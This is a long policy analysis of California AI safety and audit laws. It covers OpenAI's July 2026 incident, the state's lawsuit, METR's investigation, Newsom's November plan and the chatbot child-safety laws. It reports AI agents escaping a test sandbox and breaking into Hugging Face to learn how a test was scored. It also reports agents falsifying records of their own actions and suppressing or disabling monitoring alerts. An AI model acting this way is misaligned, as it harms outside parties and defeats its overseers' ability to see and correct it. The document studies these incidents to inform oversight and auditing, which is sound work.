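After the audit requirement was removed, Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* argued that OpenAI's complaints about regulation stifling innovation looked even weaker. That was probably right politically, because the bill now required much less of developers. But without the requirement, a developer that suspects it has broken its framework can choose not to hire an auditor.

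## OpenAI's July 2026 incident and California's lawsuit

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. No California law required an outsider to check that environment beforehand. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate in August, and the state sued the company in November. The investigation and the lawsuit show in some detail what an auditor would have had to examine.

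### An incident that SB 53 may not cover

An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out tasks with little human direction. OpenAI was measuring how well agents could hack. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI used only internally. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated with each other when they should have been working separately, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

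The attack lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. OpenAI said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. It announced the incident on July 21.

Even so, SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack to the state. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone, and there is no sign that this one did. The best argument that OpenAI had to report it is that the law separately covers models that deceive their developer. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records the researchers evaluated contained some successful falsification,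 all of it small-scale.

OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to deceive the program that scored their test, not the company. That reading seems too narrow, because a developer relies on the same records to find out what its agents did. But the deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and small falsifications in a test might not. An auditor checking OpenAI's incident reports would have had to take a position on both points.

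### METR's investigation

In late July, the nonprofit evaluator METR publicly urged AI companies to log incidents like this one systematically. It also wanted independent researchers to investigate the most serious incidents, or at least review the company's investigation, The Decoder reported. OpenAI invited METR into its own investigation around the same time.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked at OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back in early August, after they questioned how it had put together the data, and again in mid-August, after they pointed out that the data was incomplete. They spent six days there in total and published their report on August 26.

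OpenAI gave the researchers more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and unedited reasoning. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the researchers left much of the analysis to AI agents that they called "often-unreliable". METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

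The investigation was narrow. OpenAI set the period it covered, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts came from July 7 or later. It didn't cover earlier incidents during training, a later attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure, how OpenAI had investigated, or its plans to fix the problems. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. The researchers mostly asked how the agents behaved and why. An auditor would have started by asking who at OpenAI was responsible for the isolation, who was watching, and why nobody noticed for days.

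OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited the report to 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, while a private version for the company had more than 100. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted it. The researchers also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI.

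METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and it worried that its report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in the future. It acknowledged that these concerns "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redacting the report, but it stood by its substantive conclusions.

The investigation did correct one important point in the public account. OpenAI had reported that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test, and Hugging Face had reached a similar view. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI probably couldn't have produced this finding as credibly alone. But the finding did the company little harm, so it is weak evidence of how METR would have handled a damaging one.

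### The arrangement under the new independence rules

METR wouldn't have needed to register under AB 1405 even if the ban on unregistered auditors had already begun, because it wasn't checking compliance with state law. Comparing its work with the new rules is still useful, since the same few organizations will probably do both compliance audits and work like METR's.

METR's financial arrangements were stricter than AB 1405 or SB 813 requires, because it refuses payment for such work and used the credits on the investigation itself.

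It is harder to say whether the arrangement would meet SB 813's requirement that an IVO be free of the company's control when it reaches its conclusions. OpenAI didn't choose METR's conclusions, but it chose the dates and could remove facts that supported those conclusions. The arrangement would probably meet the requirement, because controlling the scope and the published text isn't quite the same as controlling the conclusions. The Government Operations Agency could close this gap in its criteria for IVOs, for example by refusing to designate an organization that lets a company edit its findings for any reason except to protect security and trade secrets.

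AB 1405 would have changed little. OpenAI could still have negotiated the same narrow scope. The law also doesn't require publication, so METR's redacted report gave the public more information than a registered auditor would have had to provide.

The wish to stay on good terms with OpenAI is the most serious problem, and the independence rules barely address it. Hoping for future access probably isn't the kind of business tie that disqualifies an auditor under AB 1405, since that would rule out every auditor that wanted repeat work. A registered auditor must also be objective, and METR's admission that it felt this pressure would count against it. But an auditor that felt the same pressure and didn't disclose it would appear more independent.

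Better rules on conflicts of interest can't solve this while the company decides whether anyone can investigate. The federal National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes without needing the airline's consent, and publishes its own findings. California has given nobody that power over AI incidents.

### The state's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta had some leverage over OpenAI before the incident. In 2025 the company signed a binding agreement in return for approval of its corporate restructuring. The agreement contained security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes Politico's reporting. Bonta had opened a formal investigation of the incident by early September 2026. His office served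 an investigative subpoena on September 30, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

On November 16 Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on two much older parts of California law. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights a community shares, and is more often used against problems like pollution.

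SB 53 does not appear in the complaint's caption or opening paragraphs. It could still matter to the case, because courts can treat a violation of another statute as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. But the state can win without proving that OpenAI broke SB 53.

Bonta alleges that the attack was foreseeable. According to the complaint, OpenAI knew that its models could carry out cyberattacks and behave deceptively, deliberately removed safeguards while testing them, and used a "flawed and exploitable" test environment. OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. In the weeks before the attack, it allegedly "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies.

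The complaint covers more than Hugging Face. Xinhua reported that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. In one case, agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. Bonta accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

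The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. It also wants restitution, any profits from the violations, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. If it instead counted each customer whom OpenAI misled, and there were 100,000 of them, the total would be $500 million.

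OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singled out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with the Attorney General.

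The point about other laboratories has some support. Four days earlier, a group of nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents involving Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's, including a false report to the Philadelphia police. But similar problems at other companies would be a better reason to sue them too than to drop this case, and would not refute the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions.

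### Suing without SB 53

Bonta hasn't explained the choice of laws, but there are good practical reasons for it. SB 53's penalty section provides for fines, but not for the court orders that Bonta wants most. To prove that OpenAI broke its framework, the state would also have to identify a specific promise in it, and the "internal policies" in the complaint may not be in that document. If most of the 80 losses of control injured nobody, SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report them. The nonprofits couldn't seek SB 53's penalties because only the Attorney General can.

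Bonta could have brought much the same case even if an SB 53 auditor had confirmed that OpenAI published its framework, filed its reports on time and kept every precise promise.

Compliance with the fraud part of the Unfair Competition Law is fairly easy to audit. If a company tells customers that it watches its tests constantly, an auditor can ask who was on duty, which alerts they received and how long they took to respond. The company's process for checking such claims before publication is a control it needs to comply with state law, so an audit of that process would arguably be a covered AI audit.

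Public nuisance is much harder because the law lists no required controls, and a judge decides after the fact whether the danger to the public was unreasonable. Any safeguard that prevents a nuisance is arguably "necessary for compliance with state law", but that reading would cover nearly every safety measure, so AB 1405's definition would exclude very little. An auditor would also have no criteria to apply. It could check the safeguards against a recognized security standard instead, and under SB 813 a court could consider that audit if the state had identified the standard.

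The 2025 restructuring agreement raises a similar problem. It requires a safety committee, which is clearly an internal control, and an auditor could easily check whether the committee reviewed each model. But a firm hired only to check compliance with the agreement might not need to register, because a binding agreement with the Attorney General isn't a statute or a regulation.

An earlier audit could also have helped the state. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the warning signs, which are very different failures. If an auditor had described the signs in a June report, OpenAI could hardly claim to have missed them. A future Attorney General who gets too little information from a developer could also subpoena the records that AB 1405 requires auditors to keep.

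### The earlier allegation under SB 53

In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. Fortune reported that OpenAI interpreted the disputed safeguards against deception and sabotage as applying only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which roughly means the ability to work through a long task without human help.

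No public enforcement action appears to have followed, and no court has ruled on either reading. The July incident involved different models, so it doesn't settle the question. But it shows why the condition matters, because hundreds of agents pursued an unauthorized project for days.

An auditor could have learned more than the Midas Project, which had to work from public documents. OpenAI's answer depended on the model lacking long-range autonomy, so the auditor would have asked how and when the company had measured this. If OpenAI had a good test result from before the release, its defense would have been reasonable on the facts, even if the wording was poor. Without one, OpenAI would have been relying on an exception without having checked whether it applied.

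### What an audit could have found beforehand

An auditor who visited OpenAI in the spring of 2026 could have examined most of the failures that Bonta alleges. The table separates the auditor's work from what only an investigator could do after the attack.

| Question | Audit before July | Investigation after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Did the test environment isolate the agents? | Check whether staff had tried to break the isolation and fixed the faults they found | Find out how the agents got out |
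| Would staff notice an escape? | Trigger a harmless test alert and time the response | Explain why Hugging Face noticed first |
| Had agents escaped before? | Compare a sample of activity logs with the company's list of incidents | Search all the logs again, knowing what to look for |
| Who agreed to remove safeguards during tests? | Ask for the approvals and any conditions attached | Find out whether staff met those conditions |
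| Did public statements match practice? | Compare each claim with the evidence for it | Find out who knew that a claim was false |
| Why did the agents attack Hugging Face? | Not possible | Read their messages and reasoning |
| Did their training lead to this behavior? | Not possible, though tests might have shown a tendency to cheat | Study the training and run experiments |

The second row is the most important because isolation will sometimes fail, and a company can't expect to predict every way a capable agent might get out. If an auditor had found that staff took days to respond to a test alert, OpenAI would have had a clear problem that was fairly cheap to fix. Quick detection might not have prevented the break-in, but it could have shortened an attack that lasted more than two days.

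An audit might still have missed all this. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to promise any particular response time or to test its isolation. If OpenAI's framework was vague about test environments, a strict compliance audit would have had little to compare them with. An auditor who came once a year, in January, could also easily have come before the warning signs appeared. Bonta describes signs in the weeks before the attack, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* refers to a "months-long breakout".

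The question in the last row of the table is still largely unanswered. METR had argued that investigators should ask how training and working conditions gave rise to an agent's motives. But OpenAI's terms for the investigation excluded the earlier incidents that happened during training, so METR could explain what the agents' motives were much better than how they arose. Without that explanation, OpenAI can build a stronger barrier around its agents but can't be confident that future agents won't try to get past it.

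### Checking the repairs

OpenAI says it is building more isolated test environments, tightening access to the internet and adding monitoring. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that, on the day of the lawsuit, the company announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing. Monitoring at that stage makes sense because the July attack happened during internal testing. How much it helps will depend on whether the evaluators can see the company's alerts and logs, and whether they can publish what they find.

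Someone outside the company should check the repairs, because they were outside METR's scope. Boone reported that OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and even disable the monitoring. A company could therefore install everything it promised and still not see what its agents were doing.

Auditors of internal controls routinely check such repairs. The lawsuit could make these checks compulsory for OpenAI before California requires them of anyone else, because a judge could order outside assessments or OpenAI could accept them in a settlement. Regulators have often required such assessments of companies that failed to protect customers' data.

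## Newsom's September 2026 order and the November plan for mandatory standards

Nine days after signing AB 1405 and SB 813, Newsom issued an executive order that shortened the state's deadlines under both laws and asked for advice on tougher laws. The state published that advice on November 18, two days after Bonta sued OpenAI. It recommends mandatory outside audits, safety standards written by the state, and an emergency power to shut down dangerous models.

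Neither document binds AI companies. The order instructs state agencies, and the plan's main recommendations need new legislation. Legislators introduced the first bills on December 7.

### What the order requires

*Executive Order N-9-26* took effect when Governor Newsom signed it on September 18, 2026. It gives the Government Operations Agency three tasks.

| Task | Deadline in the 2026 laws | Deadline in the order |
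|---|---|---|
| Publish the application requirements, procedures and criteria for IVOs | January 1, 2028 | May 1, 2027 |
| Set up the registry of AI auditors and start running it | January 1, 2029 | December 1, 2027 |
| Recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws | None | November 16, 2026 |

Newsom's order gives the agency an earlier deadline but can't change the statute, so auditors still don't have to register until January 1, 2029. If the agency meets the new deadline, auditors will have 13 months to register before the ban on unregistered auditors begins.

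The May deadline will be hard to meet. SB 813 takes effect on January 1, 2027, which leaves four months. If the criteria have to go through California's formal rulemaking process, the public gets at least 45 days to comment, and state lawyers then have up to 30 working days to review them. In that case, the agency would need to publish a draft by about the end of January, before its working groups could contribute much. The order also sets no date for designating the first IVO.

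For the third task, Newsom told the agency to consult the Office of Emergency Services and national experts on at least four possible changes to the law:

- making large frontier developers embed IVOs in their laboratories for periodic audits and evaluations
- having outsiders verify developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an IVO regularly checking that it works
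- counting more losses of control as critical safety incidents, including those that developers had recently reported.

The first three would give work to IVOs, although none exists yet. Newsom didn't ask about a role for registered AI auditors, which makes some sense because, unlike IVOs, those auditors don't have to show expertise. But an IVO that checked developers' compliance with their own frameworks would also have to register as an AI auditor from 2029.

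### State standards instead of the companies' own

The order's second option would have had outsiders verify a developer's documents under standards "determined to be adequate by an independent verification organization" (IVO). An IVO could have approved a standard and then applied it to its own client. If several IVOs competed for the same few developers, the one with the easiest standard would have had an advantage.

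Under the November recommendations, the state would set baseline standards, and companies would undergo independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

Mandatory standards would fill the largest gap in SB 53, which lets developers choose their own danger thresholds. If a state standard required extra safeguards for any model that completed more than 50% of a set of cyberattack tasks, an auditor could report that the 60% threshold in the earlier example is too high.

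Somebody would still have to choose the 50%. The state plans to refer to national and international standards, but few of them deal with the most serious risks from frontier models. The California Chamber of Commerce's old complaint about missing standards therefore applies more strongly to this plan than it did to AB 1405, which didn't require anyone to hire an auditor. The state could start with standards for things that are easier to measure, such as how often a company tests the isolation of its agents and how quickly staff respond to an alert. Those standards would also have been more useful in July than a threshold for hacking ability.

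It isn't clear how widely the standards would apply. Newsom's office described them as baseline standards for "all AI developers", which, taken literally, would include a student who trains a small model at home, but the bills that followed are much narrower.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a reprint of a CalMatters story, gives the most detailed public account of the other recommendations. The state would license IVOs and could revoke the license of one that wasn't independent or expert enough. SB 813 already lets the agency end an IVO's designation, but no work in California requires that designation. If the law required developers to use licensed IVOs, losing a license could put an IVO out of business.

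The expert group also suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to developers. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies in order to keep working with them. METR had described the same pressure in its report on the Hugging Face attack. A state-assigned auditor doesn't need to please the developer to get the next job, so assignment would do more for independence than any conflict-of-interest rule in the 2026 laws.

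However, assigning auditors only works if there are enough of them. If only three organizations can test a model for biological weapons risk, and two of them have recently advised its developer, the state has just one left to assign.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, noted that the state had left the legislature to decide who selects the auditors and who pays them. His comments appear in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of reactions to the plan. One recommendation implies that companies will pay, since it would add a surcharge to their audit fees to fund CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster.

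The surcharge probably wouldn't raise much. If five developers each paid $10 million a year for audits, a 10% surcharge would bring in $5 million a year. That is about 12 times the value of the free computing credits METR used in its investigation, but far too little to build a large cluster. The money would be most useful if auditors could run their own tests on CalCompute, because they would then depend less on credits from the companies they investigate.

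An auditor who is embedded in a laboratory and works beside its engineers every day will learn far more than an annual visitor, but may also come to see things as the engineers do. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at nuclear power plants, limits how long they can stay at one site. California could do the same for AI auditors, although AB 1405 and SB 813 contain no such limit.

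The plan would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. This would help close SB 53's gap in protection for outside auditors, who would often count as contractors. An auditor who found that a developer had hidden an incident could then report it with less fear of retaliation.

### Shutdowns and faster incident reports

Under the plan, a developer would have to show that it can shut down its models in an emergency. The state could order an immediate shutdown if the developer refused to contain a dangerous system.

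A shutdown order can't stop an attack that neither the company nor the state has noticed, which was the problem in July. An order also does little about copies of a model already on other people's computers. The power would be most useful when a company knows about a problem but disagrees with the state about how serious it is, so it matters who decides and on what evidence. Bullock had expected this part of the plan to be "kind of silly" but thought its advice on emergency powers was useful.

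For auditors, the required shutdown procedure may matter more than the state's power to order a shutdown. An auditor could ask for a drill, time it, and check whether any copies of the model kept running. Since state law would require the procedure, this test would be a covered AI audit without amending AB 1405. Every new duty in the plan would widen the auditors' work in the same way.

Developers would have to report more kinds of incidents, and they would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical ones. The shorter deadline makes it more important to define when a company "discovers" an incident. In the earlier example, nine days passed between the automated alert and the engineers' confirmation, several times the new deadline.

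Companies will often not know all the facts within 48 hours. The state could reasonably ask for a short notice by then and a full account later, since the early report is meant to let officials respond.

### Limits on AI that improves AI

The plan's newest idea concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and the state could cap such work. Newsom's office argued that people could otherwise lose the ability to see and control how AI develops.

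Bullock described this as a ban, while the governor's office called it a power to impose a cap. A ban would apply at once, but the state might never use a power to impose a cap. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of frontier AI, wanted the IVOs' first priority to be monitoring steps toward self-improvement.

Auditors can count the computing power a company uses, but they will find it harder to decide what it was used for. If an engineer asks a coding agent to fix an error in a training program, is that automated AI development? A company that wanted to stay under a cap would have a reason to say no. An auditor would need a legal definition and access to the company's records of its computing jobs.

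### What returns from SB 1047

Some of these ideas come from the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, CalMatters, 2026) attributes the change to growing public alarm about catastrophic harm. Several leaders of AI companies had also backed slowing AI development that September, which made the change politically easier.

The new plan would bring back SB 1047's outside audit in a stronger form. SB 1047 would have required one audit a year, by an auditor the developer hired. Under the plan, outsiders would check the company at every stage, and the state might be allowed to choose them. SB 1047 would also have made developers build the ability to shut their models down, and the plan would add a state power to order a shutdown.

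SB 1047 also included CalCompute, but that part of the bill would have taken effect only if a later budget funded it, according to LegiPlex's summary. SB 53 revived the planning for the cluster, and the November surcharge is an attempt to raise some of the money.

Newsom's office didn't announce that it would revive SB 1047's ban on releasing a model with an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. A state safety standard could have much the same effect, but developers would know more about what it required before they released a model. That improves on SB 1047, provided the state writes the standards clearly.

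### The bills of December 7

Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, introduced AB 1 on the day legislators returned to Sacramento. It would amend SB 53 and rename it the ASSURE Act. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (Bauer-Kahan, 2026) lists two advocacy groups, Secure AI Project and Encode AI, as sponsors. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, reported that Bonta and the state's Department of Justice were also sponsoring the bill and that the Assembly's speaker was a co-author. His review of the text, *RTFB* (2026), describes AB 1 as carrying out the November recommendations and in places going further.

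The table compares the plan and the bill with current law.

| | Law in 2026 | November plan | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have outside checks | Nobody | "All AI companies", according to the governor's office | Large frontier developers |
| Who counts as a large frontier developer | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Heavy spending on AI research would be enough | Frontier developers that spend over $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development |
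| Main standard | The developer's own framework | Minimum standards set by the state | SB 53 with added safety requirements |
| How often | When the developer chooses | At every stage of training, development and deployment | Evaluators embedded in the company |
| Who chooses the auditor | The developer | Possibly the state | The state |
| Who receives the report | The developer | Not named in the announcement | Not named in Bauer-Kahan's summary |
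| Deadline for reporting critical incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 48 hours | 24 hours, or one hour if there is an imminent risk to life |
| Emergency powers | None in SB 53 | The state could order a shutdown | The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders |

AB 1 would also require developers to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk both before using it internally and before releasing it. That would fix the weakness in SB 53 that lets a company send the state no summary if it has not assessed internal use. The requirement is also relevant to the July incident, because OpenAI used one of the models involved only in-house.

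As Bauer-Kahan summarizes it, the bill does not specify how its "embedded evaluators" relate to the auditors California already has. An organization could in principle be an IVO, a registered AI auditor and an embedded evaluator at once, subject to three sets of independence rules. Legislators could avoid this by making IVO status the qualification for embedded evaluators.

The row on who receives the report may be the most important. If only the developer received an evaluator's findings, the state would require audits without learning their results. SB 1047 and the early version of SB 53 both gave the Attorney General some access to the results, so legislators could copy those provisions.

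Sen. Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, takes up the plan's ideas on self-improvement. According to Mowshowitz, it would limit the share of computing power that developers can devote to AI research, set minimum spending on safety and security, and delay the use of new models in AI research. The state could also limit how fast or how far AI capabilities advance.

A limit on the share of computing power that a company can use for AI research would favor the largest companies. If the limit were 10%, a company with 100,000 chips could use 10,000 of them for research. If it bought another 50,000 to serve its customers, it could use 15,000, even though the research would be no safer. A fixed limit would avoid this, but the state would have to revise it as chips improved.

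State senators introduced a separate package that includes safety standards, emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). An auditor could check a complete ban more easily than a percentage, but would still need a definition of self-improvement.

### New definitions and the Department of Technology

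The bills have moved ahead of the official process for updating SB 53. The Department of Technology's first annual advice on the law's definitions isn't due until January 1, 2027. When Newsom signed SB 53, his office said this advice would draw on outside input, technological developments and international standards.

AB 1 would already change two of the definitions. It would replace the revenue test and, according to Mowshowitz, lower the threshold for a frontier model from 10^26 to 10^25 training operations. AB 1 would therefore cover a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, which SB 53 does not.

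The spending test partly addresses the trade groups' criticism of SB 53's revenue threshold, and AVERI praised the November plan for the same change. But research spending may be harder for an outsider to check than revenue. If a company spends $180 million on AI research and classifies $90 million as work on frontier models, an auditor would have to examine how it divided the salaries and computing costs. The department has to consider such difficulties, so its advice would be useful even if it arrives after the bill.

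### What changes with the new governor

Newsom leaves office on January 4, 2027, and Xavier Becerra, a former state attorney general, succeeds him. The executive order stays in force until a governor changes or withdraws it. Both of its 2027 deadlines fall in Becerra's term, so he could postpone or cancel them without asking the legislature. The order creates no enforceable rights against the state, so nobody could use it to make the agency meet the deadlines.

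Becerra cannot cancel the later deadlines in the statutes, which would still bind the agency if he dropped the order.

The November plan has no legal force, and whether it takes effect depends on bills that Becerra, not Newsom, will sign or veto. Becerra called the plan "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers. That list did not include a cap on self-improvement, which doesn't mean he opposes one but makes his position on SB 27 less certain than his position on AB 1.

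Newsom had raised the possibility of a special legislative session, and AVERI urged him to call one or act under existing powers. The December bills will instead go through the ordinary session, which starts in earnest on January 4 (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). A California law passed in 2027 would normally take effect on January 1, 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted to pass it as an urgency measure.

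The agency will therefore probably finish its IVO criteria while legislators are still debating AB 1. Criteria written for voluntary assessments may not suit evaluators who work inside a company for months. To avoid doing the work twice, the agency could ask applicants in May how they would protect a developer's secrets and keep their staff independent during a long assignment.

### The reactions

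Newsom's office published only favorable reactions, and some came from people with a stake in the plan. Andrew Freedman, whose organization Fathom sponsored SB 813, called the report a "full-throated endorsement of IVOs". Thomas Woodside, whose group Secure AI Project is now sponsoring AB 1, also praised it. Bullock's and AVERI's comments are more informative because they point to specific choices in the plan, although AVERI exists to promote this kind of audit.

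Anthropic was encouraged that the report had advanced the discussion of independent evaluation, according to Lost Coast Outpost, but this falls short of endorsing the whole plan. Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI, strongly supported many of the report's ideas and later both bills, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hoped that Google would support the bills. Both were speaking for themselves. Mowshowitz also cites the commentator known as Roon, who liked AB 1 but worried about SB 27's limits on shares of computing power.

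The business groups' earlier objections to SB 53 and the auditor laws, particularly about short reporting deadlines and missing standards, apply to much of this plan. Mowshowitz expected critics to add that the rules would protect the leading companies from competition. He replied that the bills restrict only frontier developers and would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage.

His reply is right about small companies but less convincing about those just above the threshold. If embedded evaluators cost $5 million a year, they would take up 5% of a $100 million research budget but 0.05% of a $10 billion one. Fees that rise with a company's spending would reduce this difference.

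A broader objection is that the state is acting before it knows which safeguards work. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy by letting companies design their own risk management and disclose the results. Acting too early could lock in ineffective rules, but waiting could leave the public exposed to serious harm.

SB 53 has not produced the evidence it should have, though. Bauer-Kahan points out that it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met the law's threshold for a report, and that companies voluntarily disclosed much of what the public knows. This is a strong argument for the wider reporting duty and for evaluators who can see a company's records, but a weaker one for fixed limits on AI research, because legislators would have to set those limits with the little evidence they now have.

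Newsom also called on Congress and President Trump to adopt the plan or treat it as a minimum, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). As a likely presidential candidate, he benefits politically from the contrast with Trump, who had called the industry's appeals for a slowdown a "conspiracy". Rob Reich of Stanford University, one of the four experts who advised the state, said that a frontier developer's cafeteria gets more oversight than its AI models. SB 53 gives nobody the right to inspect a developer's models without an invitation, as health inspectors can do with its kitchen.

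## The 2026 laws on chatbots, work and healthcare

On September 10, 2026, the day after signing AB 1405 and SB 813, Newsom signed SB 1119, which will require large operators of companion chatbots to hire independent auditors to check how they protect children. It appears to be California's first law requiring independent audits of AI. Most of the session's other AI laws impose duties that an auditor could check, but leave the checking to state agencies, courts and the companies themselves.

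### The 2025 chatbot law

SB 1119 builds on SB 243, another bill by Sen. Steve Padilla, which took effect on January 1, 2026. SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) points out that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on how the company markets it. It therefore probably covers some general-purpose chatbots, including those from frontier developers. It excludes customer service bots, some video game bots and stand-alone voice assistants.

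Under SB 243, an operator must say that its chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise take it for a human. The operator must also have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and publish details of the protocol. An auditor could test the referrals by running scripted conversations and checking how often the referral appears and whether it still appears late in a long chat.

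SB 243 gave extra protection to users whom the operator knew to be minors. The operator had to tell them that they were talking to an AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. Limiting these duties to known minors weakened the protection, because an operator that never asked about age had little to do. SB 243 also doesn't require an outside audit, because legislators removed that clause before the bill passed.

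SB 1119 keeps the general rules but deletes the ones for known minors. The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) starts the replacement rules on July 1, 2027, but does not delay the deletion, which should take effect on January 1, 2027. For those six months, California therefore seems to have no chatbot law that requires a break reminder for a known 13-year-old. Operators would be foolish to switch off their existing safeguards, and they could still be sued under other laws. But an auditor reviewing early 2027 would have almost no specific rules on minors to apply.

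### What SB 1119 requires

Legislators named SB 1119 "Adam's Law" after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT.

An operator must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. For apps, it will mostly rely on an age signal from the phone's operating system or app store. For browsers, it must meet the standard in California's 2024 social media law. Eichen and Leong report that the Attorney General's proposed rules under that law would allow facial age estimation and government identification but reject a user's own statement of age. An operator that excludes children must publicly describe how it checks ages but is exempt from most of the other duties.

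An operator that admits children must start them with restrictive settings that only a parent can change:

- no more than one hour in a single session
- no more than two hours a day across all the operator's companion chatbots
- no push notifications
- no memory carried from one conversation to the next, with an exception for users aged 16 and 17 if the operator has safeguards against the risks of memory.

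It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from doing 14 things with a child. Some are fairly easy to recognize, such as claiming to be conscious, simulating romantic interest or telling the child how to get around parental controls. Others are matters of degree, such as "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context", so two auditors could read the same conversations and disagree about how many contained too much flattery.

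Under the crisis rule, an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm can either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct way to reach the 988 crisis line or an equivalent. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, wrote that an operator will have to alert parents if its chatbot detects such a threat, but the rule does not always require this. If the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

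### The company's own risk assessment

From July 1, 2027, an operator must also assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. The assessment covers physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and illegal discrimination. The operator must summarize its test results, describe its methods, and cite the public benchmarks and research it consulted. If it used only public benchmarks, it must explain why it ran no other tests.

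SB 1119 allows companies to rely on public benchmark scores but requires them to justify that choice in writing. This requirement is useful because a developer can train a model on a public benchmark, deliberately or not, until the score is a poor measure of how the model treats real children.

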